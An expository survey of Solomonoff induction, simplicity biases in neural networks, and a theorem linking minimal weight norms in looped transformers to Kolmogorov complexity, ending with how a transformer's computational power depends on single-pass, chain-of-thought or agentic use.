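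### Solomonoff induction

Learning theory uses universal machines more directly. Any method that learns from examples has to prefer some explanations over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a small puzzle. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. What does it map 0 to?

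The obvious guess is that the function leaves every number unchanged, so the answer is 0. But

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

with the result wrapped around so that 19 counts as 0, fits all three examples and turns 0 into 9. In total, $19^{16}$ functions fit, and exactly the same number of them give each possible answer. The data alone don't favour any answer. Experience with earlier puzzles doesn't help either, unless we assume that the next puzzle will resemble them.

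Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, gives more weight to shorter programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states its starting probability for a string of bits $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p) = x^*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal machine, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x^*$ stands for any output that begins with $x$. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$. If only two programs fitted the data so far, a 10-bit one predicting 1 and a 13-bit one predicting 0, the shorter program would have eight times the weight, so the next bit would be 1 with probability 8/9.

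For any program of $K$ bits that predicts a sequence, Solomonoff induction's total loss on that sequence, in bits, is at most about $K$ more than the program's, however long the sequence gets. This bound covers every program because $U$ is universal. Universality also means that replacing $U$ with another universal machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to the bound, namely the length of a program that simulates $U$ on the new machine. But that number can be arbitrarily large, so two universal machines can lead to very different predictions on the same data.

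*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a version of an argument by Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor can match this guarantee. The argument builds a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. If the predictor is computable, so is this sequence, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

### Do neural networks approximate it?

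Ebtekar and colleagues think the strongest AI systems probably approximate Solomonoff induction, at least roughly. They argue that universal approximation theorems don't explain why networks handle new data well, since even histograms can approximate any function. They rely more on evidence that networks are biased toward simple functions before training. For example, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of possible weight settings computes functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this bias extends to all short programs.

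Sterkenburg argues that we learn very little from the comparison with Solomonoff induction, because any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to it under some choice of universal machine and resource limits. No computable method has the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction special. Sterkenburg accepts that random networks favour functions whose outputs compress well, but sees this as the discovery of one particular bias. The useful next step is to find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

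Ebtekar and colleagues try to make the choice of machine less arbitrary by giving the machine access to all the information we already have, such as the contents of the internet. They prove that another predictor can then do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. This is a sensible standard for judging predictors, but it assumes unlimited computing time and doesn't identify the bias of any actual network, so Sterkenburg's objection stands on that point. An informative comparison has to specify the machine, its limits and the size of the error.

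### A version with limits on time and memory

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) gives a more specific comparison, starting with a universal machine that has fixed memory and stops after a fixed number of steps. The learner gives equal weight to all programs of exactly $T$ bits, then shifts weight towards the ones that predict the data well.

Equal weights still favour simple programs. If the machine reads only the first 20 bits of a program, the remaining bits can be anything. With $T = 100$, a 20-bit program has $2^{80}$ copies and a 30-bit program has $2^{70}$, so the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight. The learner's total error is at most the error of any program that runs within the limits, plus that program's length in bits. Unlike Solomonoff induction, this method is computable, but it can't match programs that need more time or memory than the limits allow.

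Bushnaq then replaces programs with settings of a network's weights. Take some good setting $w^*$, and let $V$ be the share of all settings whose predictions stay within $\varepsilon$ of its predictions, measured in bits, on every possible input. After $N$ examples,

$$\text{total error} \le \text{error of } w^* + N\varepsilon - \log_2 V.$$

If one setting in a billion behaves like $w^*$, the last term adds about 30 bits. The bound still applies if later examples come from a different source than earlier ones, such as indoor photographs after outdoor ones.

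This bound doesn't require a universal network and would work just as well for a family of polynomials. Universality matters when Bushnaq asks whether a network can learn nearly as well as the machine with limited time and memory, whichever program suits the data. Here "nearly" means that the network's extra error is no more than the length of the machine's description in the network's weights. Bushnaq thinks this is likely false for arbitrary architectures, since some can't simulate such a machine.

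Recurrent networks and transformers with a chain of thought can simulate a universal computer. Bushnaq originally expected this to be enough, but found the proof for transformers harder than expected and left the question open. A possible obstacle is that weights that make a network universal can exist but be extremely rare, in which case $-\log_2 V$ is enormous. Looping should help because the same weights can then handle every step of the simulation, whereas without a loop each step would need its own correct weights.

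Even a proof of this conjecture would apply only to a learner that considers all settings of the weights at once. Gradient descent moves from one setting to the next and might never reach the settings such a learner would favor.

### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay is a standard training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, and it often helps networks handle new data. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves a theorem connecting small weights to short programs in looped transformers whose working text grows by one position with every loop. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed number $\delta$ and can't exceed a fixed maximum size.

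Let $\|\theta\|_p^p$ be the sum of the sizes of all the weights, each raised to the power $p$. For $p = 2$, this is the sum of the squared weights. Let $K(f)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes a function $f$. Among the looped transformers that compute $f$, the smallest sum satisfies

$$\min \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

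The half of the proof that turns a network into a program needs neither looping nor universality. Every non-zero weight is at least $\delta$ in size, so the left side is at least the number $k$ of non-zero weights. A program can list these weights and simulate the network. Once unused neurons are removed, recording where each weight goes takes about $\log_2 k$ bits, or roughly $k \log_2 k$ bits in total. So if the shortest program for a function is long, no network with few non-zero weights can compute it.

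The other half turns a program into a network, and does need both. Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a large weight matrix. Two counters step through the matrix's rows and columns, and the network reads one bit per loop. Another set of weights, which is fixed, then simulates a universal Turing machine that runs the program, using the growing text as its tape.

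Musat cites a theorem by Arthur Jacot that links small weights in a network without a loop to the size of the smallest logic circuit for the same task, instead of the length of a program. A program that applies Rule 110 a billion times is barely longer than one that applies it ten times, but the straightforward circuit is 100 million times deeper.

The theorem describes a limit, and real networks may be far from it. For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, while the matrix in Musat's proof would have about 375,000.

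The theorem also covers only the best possible network, not the one training finds. No algorithm can find the smallest sum for every function, because that would give a good estimate of $K(f)$, which is impossible to compute in general. Musat shows that if the penalty on large weights has the right strength, the best network compresses the training data almost as well as the best choice under Solomonoff's preference for short programs. This is a reason to think weight decay helps training find networks that compress well, but it doesn't show how close gradient descent gets to the best one. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses the universality of transformers differently, to design training objectives that reward short descriptions.

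The theorem also doesn't show that random weights favour short programs. Musat considered increasingly wide looped networks with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights keeps growing with width, networks with small weight sums become vanishingly rare. If it levels off, almost none of the networks ever output anything. For the first case, Musat left open whether random weights might still favour short programs in some other way.

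### One model, three formal machines

The right formal machine for analyzing a model depends on how people use the model. Suppose a transformer with 80 layers, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens has to keep track of cups as someone swaps them.

| Use | Suitable formal machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | Threshold circuit of fixed depth | 80 layers |
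| Chain of thought within the window | Turing machine with a fixed amount of tape and a limit on steps | A million tokens, or about 17 million bits |
| Agent with files and tools | Universal Turing machine, if storage can grow | Disk space and running time |

With five cups and 1,000 swaps, a single pass through the 80-layer circuit can't work out the order after each swap from the order before it. If each swap takes at least one layer, 80 layers are enough for only 80 swaps. If the model reliably gives the right answer, it must be combining stretches of swaps in parallel. A researcher studying its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, should therefore look for rearrangements that represent whole stretches, as well as for the order of the cups after each swap.

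Treating a model's chain of thought as a tape implies that the model can't keep a long series of intermediate results entirely in its activations. In ordinary decoding, every pass depends only on the weights and the text so far. Software usually saves activations from earlier passes, but only to avoid recalculating them. So if a single pass couldn't work out an intermediate result from the original input, the tokens written since then must contain enough information to recover it, though possibly in a code that people can't easily read.

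Now suppose there are a million cups. Specifying their order takes about 18.5 million bits, more than the window can hold, so no encoding could represent every possible order there. An agent can store the order in a file of about 2.5 megabytes and change two entries for each swap. The Turing machine with growing storage shows that the system can remember information that isn't in the model's window or activations, so a researcher who examined only the model could miss almost the entire order.
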